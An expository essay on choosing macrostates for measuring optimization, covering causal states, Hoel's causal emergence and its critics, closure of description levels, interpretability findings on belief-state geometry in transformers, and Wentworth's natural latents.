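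Even an endless history may leave out something that the microstate contains. For example, a machine could store an endless list of random bits, drawn in advance, and display the next one each second. Two microstates with different lists will eventually display different bits, so refinement that starts from the displayed bit has to separate them, and it never finishes. But past bits don't help predict future ones, so every history gives the same forecast and there is only one causal state.

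"Markovian" has a strong and a weak sense, and the displayed bit satisfies only the weak one. If the list is random, the displays form a Markov process. But Kemeny and Snell's condition must hold for every starting distribution, and it fails here because starting from a particular list makes the next display certain. Mathematicians call the weaker property weak lumpability. Macrostates in thermodynamics are Markovian at best in the weak sense, because microstates in the same cell go on to different cells. If they all went to the same cell, the entropy of an isolated gas could never rise on a fixed partition.

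Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use the difference to test whether a macroscopic description is self-contained. They compare how well a macroscopic variable can be predicted from its own past and from the complete microscopic past. The description is self-contained if the microscopic past adds nothing, much as the result of the instruction c = a + b depends on the values of a and b and not on the electrons in the computer's transistors. The displayed bit fails this test because the stored list predicts it perfectly, while its own past doesn't predict it at all.

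Rosas and colleagues show that such levels form a lattice ordered by coarse-graining. Watching whether the cycle is at 0 leads to four states, watching whether it is even or odd leads to two, and watching nothing leads to one. Each of these levels is a coarsening of the one before. The dynamics determine which levels are in the lattice, and an observer's choice of variable only selects among them. This is a stronger kind of objectivity than each observer's question having a unique answer, but it doesn't make any one level the right one.

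### Subjective observations, objective refinement

Shalizi and Moore propose that the macrostates of physics are causal states. On this view, the observer chooses which variables to measure, based on their interests and instruments. The dynamics then determine whether those variables are enough to predict their own future and, if not, which distinctions to add or drop. Neither the choice nor the dynamics depends on anyone's ignorance, so Shalizi and Moore's own melting-ice objection does not apply to this account.

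Sometimes the observer's variables already define the causal states. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the current pressure, volume and temperature predict their future values as well as their whole history would, so each macrostate is a causal state. The statistical complexity then equals the information that the macroscopic variables carry about the microstate.

In other cases the causal states are finer than the observations. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field can depend on which fields it has been in before, an effect called hysteresis. An observer who records only the present field can't predict the iron's response, but one who also records either the past fields or the present magnetization can.

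More than one variable can often complete a description. Given the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, measuring either its temperature or its number of molecules produces the same macrostates. All the smallest additions leave the same amount of uncertainty once we know the original variables, so the choice between them is practical. Shalizi and Moore concede that there may be no instrument that can measure any of them, in which case the observer must keep using histories.

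Causal states can also be coarser than the observations. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules tend to line up along a common axis, called the director. The rods are the same at both ends, so the director has no head or tail. If an experimenter recorded it as an arrow, the choice between the two opposite arrows would be random. The experimenter could therefore merge opposite arrows without predicting any worse.

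If someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, each measurement doesn't help predict the next, because the molecules' motion has scrambled the gas in between. All histories are therefore equivalent, and the causal partition has a single cell. The same two variables do predict their future values when measured at short enough intervals. The observer therefore chooses the interval between measurements as well as the variables.

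Spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered internal forces, look like a counterexample because their response to a magnetic field depends on their past over an enormous range of timescales. They can take geological ages to reach equilibrium. Shalizi and Moore reply that a spin glass has many local energy minima, and that the probabilities of it being in each one contain everything relevant about its past. An energy barrier counts as impassable if the system is very unlikely to cross it during the experiment, so here too the right macrostates depend on the experiment's timescale.

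They sum up the position by saying that "Nature has no preferred questions", although it has a definite answer to each one. The optimality theorem supports the second half of this, given exact probabilities and a fixed time step. With real data, the answer also depends on how large a difference between forecasts the observer treats as significant. Shalizi and Moore admit that their theory doesn't explain why some variables are useful almost everywhere. Temperature matters for nearly every material, while the director matters only for liquid crystals, and they know of nobody who can say why. (They also suggest comparing levels by predictive efficiency, the share of a description's information that bears on its future.)

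### Starting from the goal

When we measure optimization, a natural starting point is to record only each state's rank in the target's ordering. We can put tied states in the same cell, then refine the partition until it is Markovian. Two people who agree on the target and the dynamics will then arrive at the same cells.

The refinement makes no difference to the target-size measure, because the starting cells already separate better states from worse ones. It helps the entropy-drop measure, which otherwise has no connection to the goal.

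Suppose a ball is on a staircase with four steps, each with a left and a right half, giving eight microstates. Every second, a draught blows the ball into the left half, and the ball drops one step unless it is already at the bottom. If the ball is equally likely to start in any microstate, after three seconds it is certain to be on the left half of the bottom step.

| What the goal ranks | Cells after refinement | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Fall (bits) |
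|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Side | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Height and side | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The draught's contribution doesn't count if the goal is for the ball to be low, but it is all that counts if the goal is for the ball to be on the left, because which side the ball is on never affects its height. A cruder goal, "at the bottom or not", refines to the same four cells as height, because the time the ball takes to reach the bottom depends on which step it is on. In this example, the refined partition distinguishes states by how far they are from the target.

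The entropy drops for height and for side also equal the target-size scores. The bottom step contains two of the eight places, which gives a score of 2 bits, and the left side contains four, which gives 1 bit. The measures agree because the ball starts evenly spread over all eight places and always ends in the best cell. Using the goal to choose the cells restricts which differences count, but the entropy drop still does not measure whether the system moved in the right direction.

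The staircase can lose entropy because it is an open system and friction carries energy away. When the procedure is applied to a whole isolated system, the measured entropy cannot fall. Under a reversible law on finitely many microstates, each microstate has exactly one successor, so Kemeny and Snell's condition requires all members of a cell to move to the same cell. Each cell therefore maps onto a cell of equal size, as with Wentworth and Lorell's deterministic macrostates, and the entropy stays constant.

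The eight-card shuffle, for example, appeared to remove one bit of entropy when the observer recorded only whether the ace's position was even or odd. One round of refining that partition gives {0,2}, {4,6}, {1,3} and {5,7}, and a second gives eight separate positions, on which the entropy never changes. An observer could also locate the ace by recording whether its position was even or odd before the first shuffle, after it, and after the second.

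Research on decision-making has a close counterpart called bisimulation. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and the state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading from both to each class of bisimilar states. This is Kemeny and Snell's condition applied separately to each action, with rewards in place of the starting observation.

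The available actions can change which states are grouped together. Suppose that the four-state cycle gives a reward at even states. If the only action is to let it run, there are two classes, the even states and the odd states. Adding a switch that moves the system from 0 to 1 and leaves every other state unchanged splits both classes. Using the switch loses the reward at 0 but not at 2, so those states separate. States 1 and 3 then separate too, because 1 leads to 2 and 3 leads to 0. In Wallace's account, entropy depends on an agent's means of control in much the same way, and here too the relevant actions are those of the system under study.

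*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the idea to simulated worlds for testing AI agents. The simulation only needs to reproduce the relation between the agent's actions and the outcomes that reach it, which can include rewards. For a simple robot, it can leave out quantum effects and places the robot can't go. The paper proves that every model whose state an agent could compute in real time reduces, by bisimulation, to one canonical model, which extends causal states to systems with inputs. The reduction is unique once the sets of actions and outcomes are fixed.

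Once the target is fixed, the dynamics can largely determine the partition. We still have to specify where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which actions are available, how long a time step lasts and how much mismatch to tolerate within a cell. We can settle some of these by experiment, such as which actions a machine can take, but we can't determine by experiment how many decimal places of a probability should matter.

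### Do trained networks find the same states?

If causal states come from the data and not from the person analysing it, different systems that learn to predict the same data should end up making the same distinctions. Researchers have tested this with neural networks, using sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, at each move. An ideal predictor that knows the model but can't see its current state keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states, called a belief state, and updates it after each token. In the long run, these belief states correspond to the causal states of the process.

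Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the correct belief states. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activation space. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

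In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so that process can't show whether a network represents more than its next prediction. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token and differ only in their forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network represented distinctions that matter only for later tokens, as the theory requires of an optimal predictor. No single layer contained the full pattern, which was spread over several.

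Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one token at a time. They also included two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, although compact models from the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalizations can. In transformers and one type of recurrent network, the similarities between pairs of histories matched the compact model with an R² of at least 0.99. An approximation that keeps only the last three tokens gave an R² between 0.36 and 0.88. Untrained networks fit poorly. This agreement between very different designs is good evidence that the distinctions come from the data. It isn't evidence about the choice of observation, because every network received the same tokens.

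A network's own partition can, however, be coarser than the optimal one, at least for a while. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens. Tracking all the joint possibilities would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10 and loses nothing if the processes are independent. In a trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so separate tracking loses information. At every level of this noise, the networks first settled on about 10 dimensions. At higher levels, they added more later in training as they learned to recover the information that separate tracking loses.

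These networks were small and had been trained on the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six existing open-weight language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They wrote 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data, and gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters. They used the last 5,000 positions, fitting a linear map on a fifth of the data and testing it on the rest. R² at the best layer ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

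A high R² isn't conclusive on its own, because a flexible enough linear map might fit any target, as *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) warns. Balcells and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with shuffled and with random belief states, and R² was extremely low. They also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief state at the last ten positions with the values for a different history. In the later layers, this shifted the model's predictions towards those that the inserted belief implies, while inserting an unrelated belief produced no such shift.

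The models' predictions were less impressive than their internal representations. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most closely studied model, they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters. Some accuracy seems to be lost at the output stage, because for most combinations of model and process, a linear readout from an intermediate layer predicted better than the model itself. The intervention replaced the belief state, which includes the forecast for the next token, so it could have changed the model's output through that forecast alone. The researchers could alter the rest of the belief and detect the change in later layers, but they haven't established whether it affects predictions further ahead.

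## Choosing the partition with the strongest causal description

Refinement and causal states both need a starting observation, and different observations lead to different partitions. Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing one by scoring every partition on how well its cells predict or control what happens next, then keeping the best. The scores favour descriptions that waste little information, but the highest-scoring partition can hide the target of optimization.

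### The share of information that bears on the future

Shalizi and Moore calculate predictive efficiency by dividing E, the number of bits the past carries about the future, by C, the statistical complexity.

They calculate this for a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, where the only macroscopic quantity that can fluctuate is the internal energy. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, so 28.9 bits are informative about the future, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and about half of them are informative about the microstate a nanosecond later, an efficiency of 0.5. The internal energy carries far less predictive information than the microstate, but a larger share of its information is predictive.

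The time-steps differ by a factor of a million, which Shalizi and Moore admit biases the comparison against the internal energy. Over a nanosecond, the efficiency of the internal energy would be almost 1, and over a millisecond, the efficiency of the microstates would be almost zero. They say a coarser description "emerges" from a finer one if the coarser one has a higher efficiency. Coarsening can also lower the efficiency, which Crutchfield calls submergence.

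Efficiency can't pick out a partition when the law is reversible and the number of microstates is finite. The present microstate then determines the next one, so the finest partition has an efficiency of 1 and no coarser partition can have a higher one. Many coarser partitions can equal it, including any that records only a conserved quantity.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a different score in 2013, as part of a theory they call causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines effective information as follows. Set the system to each of its n states with equal probability, let it run for one step, and measure how many bits the starting state carries about the next one:

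EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state, given the starting state)

Choosing the starting state at random, as in a randomized trial, measures each state's effect regardless of how often that state occurs naturally. The score is zero if every state has the same effect, and reaches its maximum of log₂ n if each of the n states leads with certainty to a different next state.

To score a coarser partition, the experimenter picks a cell uniformly at random, then picks a microstate uniformly at random from that cell. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses this rule.

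In one of Hoel's examples, three states move at random among themselves and a fourth always leads back to itself. If all four are equally likely at the start, they are equally likely at the next step too, so H(next state) is 2 bits. Starting in any of the first three states leaves three equally likely next states, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and starting in the fourth leaves none. The average is 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one cell, the system has two cells and never leaves the one it starts in. With both cells equally likely at the start, EI is 1 bit, which is higher than for the four-state description.

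The gap widens as the number of restless states grows. With 999 restless states and one that stays put, the full description scores about 0.01 bits, while the two-cell description still scores 1 bit.

Coarse-graining can also raise the score of a deterministic system. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. Many of the network's 64 states lead to the same next state, so it scores only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best coarse-graining has eight cells, each with a different successor, and scores 3 bits.

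Hoel splits the score into factors to show why this happens:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism measures how certain the next state is, given the present one. Degeneracy measures how much different states converge on the same effects. Merging states lowers log₂ n but can raise the difference between determinism and degeneracy by a larger factor. Under a reversible law on finitely many states, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0 before any merging, so the finest partition always scores highest.

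### Where the extra bits come from

Scott Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain comes from changing the starting distribution. In the four-state example, choosing evenly among the states gives each a probability of 1/4. Choosing evenly between the two cells gives the fourth state 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. We can separate the effects of the distribution and the partition by calculating every combination of the two.

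| Starting probabilities of the four states | Four states (bits) | Two cells (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Effective information compares the top left entry with the bottom right one. Merging the states does not change the entry in either row. More generally, if each cell's probability is the sum of its microstates' probabilities, the full description predicts at least as well as the coarse-grained one, because the microstate determines the cell.

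Hoel acknowledged that moving to a coarser description can "warp" the distribution of interventions. The 2016 paper compares this with a code for a noisy communication channel. Claude Shannon showed that the information a channel carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the most it can carry under any choice of those frequencies. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, and choosing evenly between the two cells reaches it. But the table shows that someone who knows all four states can also reach it, by choosing the fourth state half the time.

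Hoel (2021) replies to Aaronson in *A primer on causal emergence* by defending the use of a different distribution for each description. If we had to weight the positions of a light switch by their microstates, we would need to count the atoms in "up" and "down" to say how strongly the switch controls the bulb. An experimenter would instead try both positions equally often. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation.

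This is a good defence when studying what a switch can do. It is weaker when comparing partitions as ways of measuring optimization, because the reference distribution has to stay fixed across the comparison. Giving every cell the same probability replaces that distribution, just as counting cells did for the target-size measure.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that an intervention on a cell of the partition can also be ambiguous. For example, HDL and LDL cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind increases. Averaging over the cell's microstates with equal weights gives a definite answer, but the choice of equal weights is a stipulation.

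The second problem is that coarse-graining a system and then running it for several steps can give a different result from running it first and then coarse-graining it. Suppose a system cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and we group them into the cells {0,1} and {2,3}. Averaging over the states in each cell gives the system a 50% chance of staying in its cell at each step. After two steps, these coarse dynamics leave it equally likely to be in either cell, whereas the real cycle always takes it to the other cell. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee trace the problems to the averaging steps and to a uniform distribution "extraneous to the system under investigation".

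One of Eberhardt and Lee's reviewers agreed that the coarse description can score higher only because the two distributions are incompatible, but saw nothing wrong with this for studying a mechanism rather than the activity a system actually displays. Flint describes optimization in terms of where a system goes from the states it might start in, so it involves both the mechanism and the activity.

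### Dropping the size factor

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tested whether the result depends on the uniform distribution. They found that many measures of causal strength were higher at coarser scales under uniform, observed and local distributions of interventions. The only exception was overall effective information under the observed distribution, the case Aaronson had pointed out.

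*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) therefore replaces effective information with determinism minus degeneracy, leaving out the factor log₂ n. Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale, but a gain can appear without one. If the four states each have probability 1/4 and the two cells inherit probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the revised score is 0.81/2 = 0.41 for the full description and 0.81/1 = 0.81 for the two cells.

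That answers the objection about changing distributions. However, both descriptions still carry 0.81 bits about the next step, and the coarser one scores higher only because we divide by a smaller maximum. The revised score therefore rewards economy, much as predictive efficiency does. A higher score does not mean that the cells convey something the microstates don't, as "stronger causation" might suggest.

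The change does let the theory detect cases that effective information misses. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so it shows no gain from grouping, but the revised score rises from 1/3 to 1.

Hoel also discards any partition whose dynamics don't match those of the microstates. To check this, he starts the system in every possible state and compares the two descriptions over the next five steps. Any mismatch disqualifies the partition, which rules out {0,1} {2,3}. This deals with the problem of running the system for several steps, but it nearly restores the exact Markovian condition that small differences in probability can break.

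The revised theory follows a path from the microstates to ever coarser descriptions, rather than keeping just one partition, and credits each step with the score it adds. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this to every possible partition (4,140 for a system with eight states). They credit each partition with its gain over the best of the finer partitions below it, and keep those with a positive gain. In one system of six states, the microstates score 0.63. Grouping them into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while another grouping lowers it to 0.13. Most arbitrary groupings are poor descriptions, so the score rules out many of them.

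Neither version yields a gain when every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. In 2016 Hoel left open whether fundamental physics is like this. The 2025 paper adds that such perfect certainty could hold only for a model of the whole universe, and that nobody could intervene on that model from outside. In practice we measure optimization in subsystems that exchange heat and information with their surroundings, so the scores can apply even if the underlying laws are reversible.

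### Closed levels of description

Rosas and colleagues ask which descriptions are closed, or self-contained, rather than which is strongest. They distinguish three kinds of closure. A level is informationally closed if the microscopic past adds nothing to predictions of the level's future from its own past. It is causally closed if every difference in the microscopic past that matters for the level's future also shows up at that level. It is computationally closed if merging causal states of the microscopic process can produce the level's causal states.

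Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent, and for partitions of the present microstate they imply computational closure. The converse fails because a description can have computational closure for one starting distribution and still leave out a microscopic difference that affects its future.

One of their examples is a walker on a network of tightly connected communities with weak links between them. The probability of moving to another community depends only on the present community, not on the exact node. The size of the present community is also enough to predict the sizes of the communities the walker visits later. The walk therefore has at least three nested levels: the node, the community and the community's size. We could simulate either of the upper two without the levels below.

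Closure alone allows some uninteresting levels. If part of a system is pure noise, a description of the noise is closed, because nothing at any level predicts it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing causal states. Pure noise and the single-cell partition each have only one causal state, so the two count as equivalent. They also treat two exact copies of a process as one computation.

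In the four-state example, the full description and the two-cell description are both closed and have the same two causal states, since the three restless states all have the same future. On this account the two descriptions perform the same computation, whereas effective information is higher for the coarser one. Hoel objects that closure identifies valid descriptions without measuring what they add. The larger difficulty for choosing a partition is that several levels are usually closed.

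### A high score can hide the target

All these methods identify which differences between present states affect the future. An optimizer tends to remove such differences by bringing many starting states to the same end. Hoel notes that high degeneracy is a mark of attractor dynamics, in which different starting points converge. In the extreme case, a machine turns three coins to heads whatever they showed before. The next state then doesn't depend on the starting state, so effective information is zero on every partition and can't be used to choose among them.

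In a less extreme system, one partition does have the strongest causal description. Suppose a room can be tidy, have books on the floor, have clothes on the floor, or be flooded. Within an hour, a robot tidies up the books or the clothes, but a flooded room stays flooded. A tidy room stays tidy. The target is "tidy", and all four states have equal weight in both the reference distribution and the initial distribution.

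| Cells | EI (bits) | Revised score | Fall in entropy (bits) | Target-size score for "tidy" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy; books; clothes; flooded | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Tidy; books or clothes; flooded | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Not flooded; flooded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 to infinite |

Both causal scores are highest for the partition that puts the tidy room in the same cell as both kinds of mess. The robot never moves the room from one cell to the other, so the measured entropy doesn't fall. The target-size score is uncertain because the target lies inside a larger cell.

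Keeping a hierarchy of partitions doesn't solve the problem. The middle row of the table has a positive gain over the microstates, so Jansma and Hoel's method would keep it. But "tidy or books; clothes; flooded" and "tidy or clothes; books; flooded" have exactly the same causal scores, and both merge the target with a mess. All three partitions are also closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense. If we compare only their causal states, "tidy" and "untidy" merge, because both lead to a tidy room an hour later.

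In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that coarse-graining groups outcomes "we are happy to treat as equivalent", and that the gain is in explanation and prediction, since only our description has changed. For example, someone who wants to predict floods can treat a tidy room and one with books on the floor as equivalent, but someone who wants to walk across the room can't.

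*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) gives a condition that would catch this failure. A usable coarse-graining must reproduce the dynamics at its own level, and each cell must also represent its microstates well enough. "Not flooded" passes the first test but does badly on the second. If we spread the cell's probability evenly over its microstates, a room that the robot has certainly tidied gets only a one in three chance of being tidy. The second test detects the problem here because the robot actually reaches the target. If the owner instead wanted books on the floor, the cell "books or clothes" would merge that target with a different mess without causing such an error.

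A more reliable remedy is to search only among partitions that never put better and worse states in the same cell. If "tidy" must have its own cell, the partition "tidy; books or clothes; flooded" scores highest under both versions. Refining the observation "tidy or not" until it is Markovian gives the same three cells without using a score.

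## Natural abstractions as preferred macrostates

If we search only among partitions that respect the target, the choice of partition depends on the goal. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that many observers might arrive at the same groupings whatever their goals. According to the reference page *Natural Abstraction*, the information about a physical system that matters far away from it is usually much lower-dimensional than the system itself. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. For example, a mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves.

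The mouse and cat example comes from *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), which separates two claims within the hypothesis. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions, and the second is that these abstractions consist of information that many parts of a system carry at once. The second claim is mathematical enough to define a partition.

### What survives in a gas

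Suppose an observer knows the positions and velocities of the molecules in a sealed, insulated box with only a tiny error. Every collision multiplies that error. If each collision made it ten times larger, an uncertainty of one part in 10³⁰ would grow to the size of the quantity itself after 30 collisions. A molecule of air goes through that many in a few billionths of a second.

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, argues that the observer's error soon swamps everything about the gas except the quantities that collisions can't change, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The observer then can't predict the gas any better than someone who knows only those three numbers. Wentworth says this is equally true of a human, an alien and a superintelligence, because it follows from the chaotic motion of the gas and not from how anyone thinks. In an interview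 on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described abstraction as "mostly about the structure of the world".

The argument depends on both chaos and some initial uncertainty, however small. The uncertainty is necessary because the laws of motion are reversible, so the gas loses no information, and chaos only makes that information useless to anyone with finite precision. Without chaos, the information can remain usable. In Hahn's spin-echo experiments, information about the nuclei's starting directions is still recoverable long after the signal has disappeared, so energy, number and volume would be an incomplete summary.

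### Mediation and redundancy

To make the idea exact, divide a system into two parts and write X₁ and X₂ for what someone could observe of each. A latent, Λ, is a variable that a model uses to explain the observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

Mediation: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

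Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1

Mediation means that the two parts are independent given Λ. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature roughly satisfies both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk has nearly the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. Causal states also make the past and future independent, but only the past has to determine them.

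Real systems rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the approximate versions allow an error of ε bits:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The first quantity is the information the parts still share after you learn Λ. Each of the other two is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you observe one part.

Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 60% of the time and the other half land heads 40% of the time. Someone draws one at random and flips it 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second 1,000 flips. The kind of coin mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, because flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. It is also almost perfectly redundant, because guessing the kind from whether either X₁ or X₂ alone has more heads or tails is wrong only about once in ten billion tries.

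In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the coin's bias is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The exact bias still mediates, but no finite run of flips determines it. A cruder summary, whether the first 1,000 flips are mostly heads, is much easier to recover. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair.

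But the cruder summary, whether the first half is mostly heads, is a poor mediator because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two halves share. We can account for more by dividing the number of heads in the first half into more ranges of equal width.

| Ranges | Uncertainty about the range after seeing only the second half (bits) | Information the halves still share (bits) | Total error (bits) |
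|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

With few ranges, the summary leaves out too much, and with many, we can't identify the right one from the second half of the flips. Quadrupling the number of flips adds about one bit to the information the halves share, which favours a finer division. The boundary is obvious for the box with two kinds of coin, but when every bias is possible, the best number of ranges depends on how much data there is and how we weigh the two errors.

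### Translating between two models

Two people can make identical predictions with models that have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one of them, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of the latent used by the other, Bob. They make the following assumptions:

- Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the data.
- They agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂.
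- Their models give the same joint probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- In each model, the latent mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Alice and Bob can disagree about any other data, and Bob can use any latent that mediates. By the theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

For the "if" part, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.

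For the "only if" part, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once you know X₁, observing it again tells you nothing more about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each variable, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee also survives small errors. Write A for Alice's latent and B for Bob's:

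H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

If Bob uses the coin's exact bias and Alice uses "the first half is mostly heads", the first two terms are zero and the third is 0.058, so Bob has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's summary. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12. Alice's summary doesn't mediate well, but this half of the theorem requires only that it be redundant.

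If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they group the data in the same way. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) describes a closely related concept from information theory, the "maximal common part" of several variables, which is the most detailed variable that is a function of each of them. It is unique except for the names of its values. An exact natural latent is always the maximal common part, but the converse can fail because the maximal common part may not mediate between the variables.

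For example, suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of heads and tails can occur, so only a constant can be computed exactly from either variable alone. A constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that X₁ and X₂ share, so there is no exact natural latent.

The theorem is also weaker than the hypothesis about minds. It shows that Bob could compute Alice's summary, but he might track X₁ in full and never use the summary. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because they are the smallest summaries that mediate. This argument is plausible but informal. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem showed that different minds would settle on the same abstractions.

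They also objected that information theory ignores the difficulty of computing one variable from another. If Bob's latent is an encrypted version of Alice's, each determines the other, but Alice and Bob may be unable to translate between them. Wentworth accepted this, and *The Plan* still lists the representation of natural latents as an open problem. How a latent is represented matters a great deal for communication, but it doesn't affect the number of bits counted, because encrypting the labels of a partition doesn't change its cells.

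### When a latent is a partition

If the microstate determines a latent's value, the latent partitions the state space into cells of microstates that share the same value. Exact natural latents always define such a partition. Suppose someone fills two boxes with either red balls or blue balls, using the same colour for both, and shakes each box separately. The two arrangements are independent given the colour, and either box reveals the colour, so the colour is an exact natural latent that divides the possible arrangements into two cells, red and blue.

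Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition, which they call a stochastic natural latent. It keeps mediation but replaces the two redundancy conditions with

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

After you observe one part, observing the other adds almost no information about Λ, but you may still be unsure of Λ's value. If Λ is the colour of the balls together with the result of a coin toss, it satisfies this definition exactly. But the balls don't reveal the toss, so a single arrangement is compatible with two values of Λ. This latent therefore gives each arrangement a probability for each value instead of putting it in one cell.

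In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gave a more familiar example. Whether your bathroom mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin may add almost no information about the temperature, yet you still don't know exactly what the temperature is. A cruder latent, whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, does give a partition. Another reader noted that this works only if mirrors fog and skin reacts at about the same temperature.

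Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a partition that is nearly as good also exists. They published a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported cases in which the error from one step was unbounded, and evidence that the conjecture was true anyway. It also suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

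That took seven months. David Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, used large language models to produce a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a partition Γ such that

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

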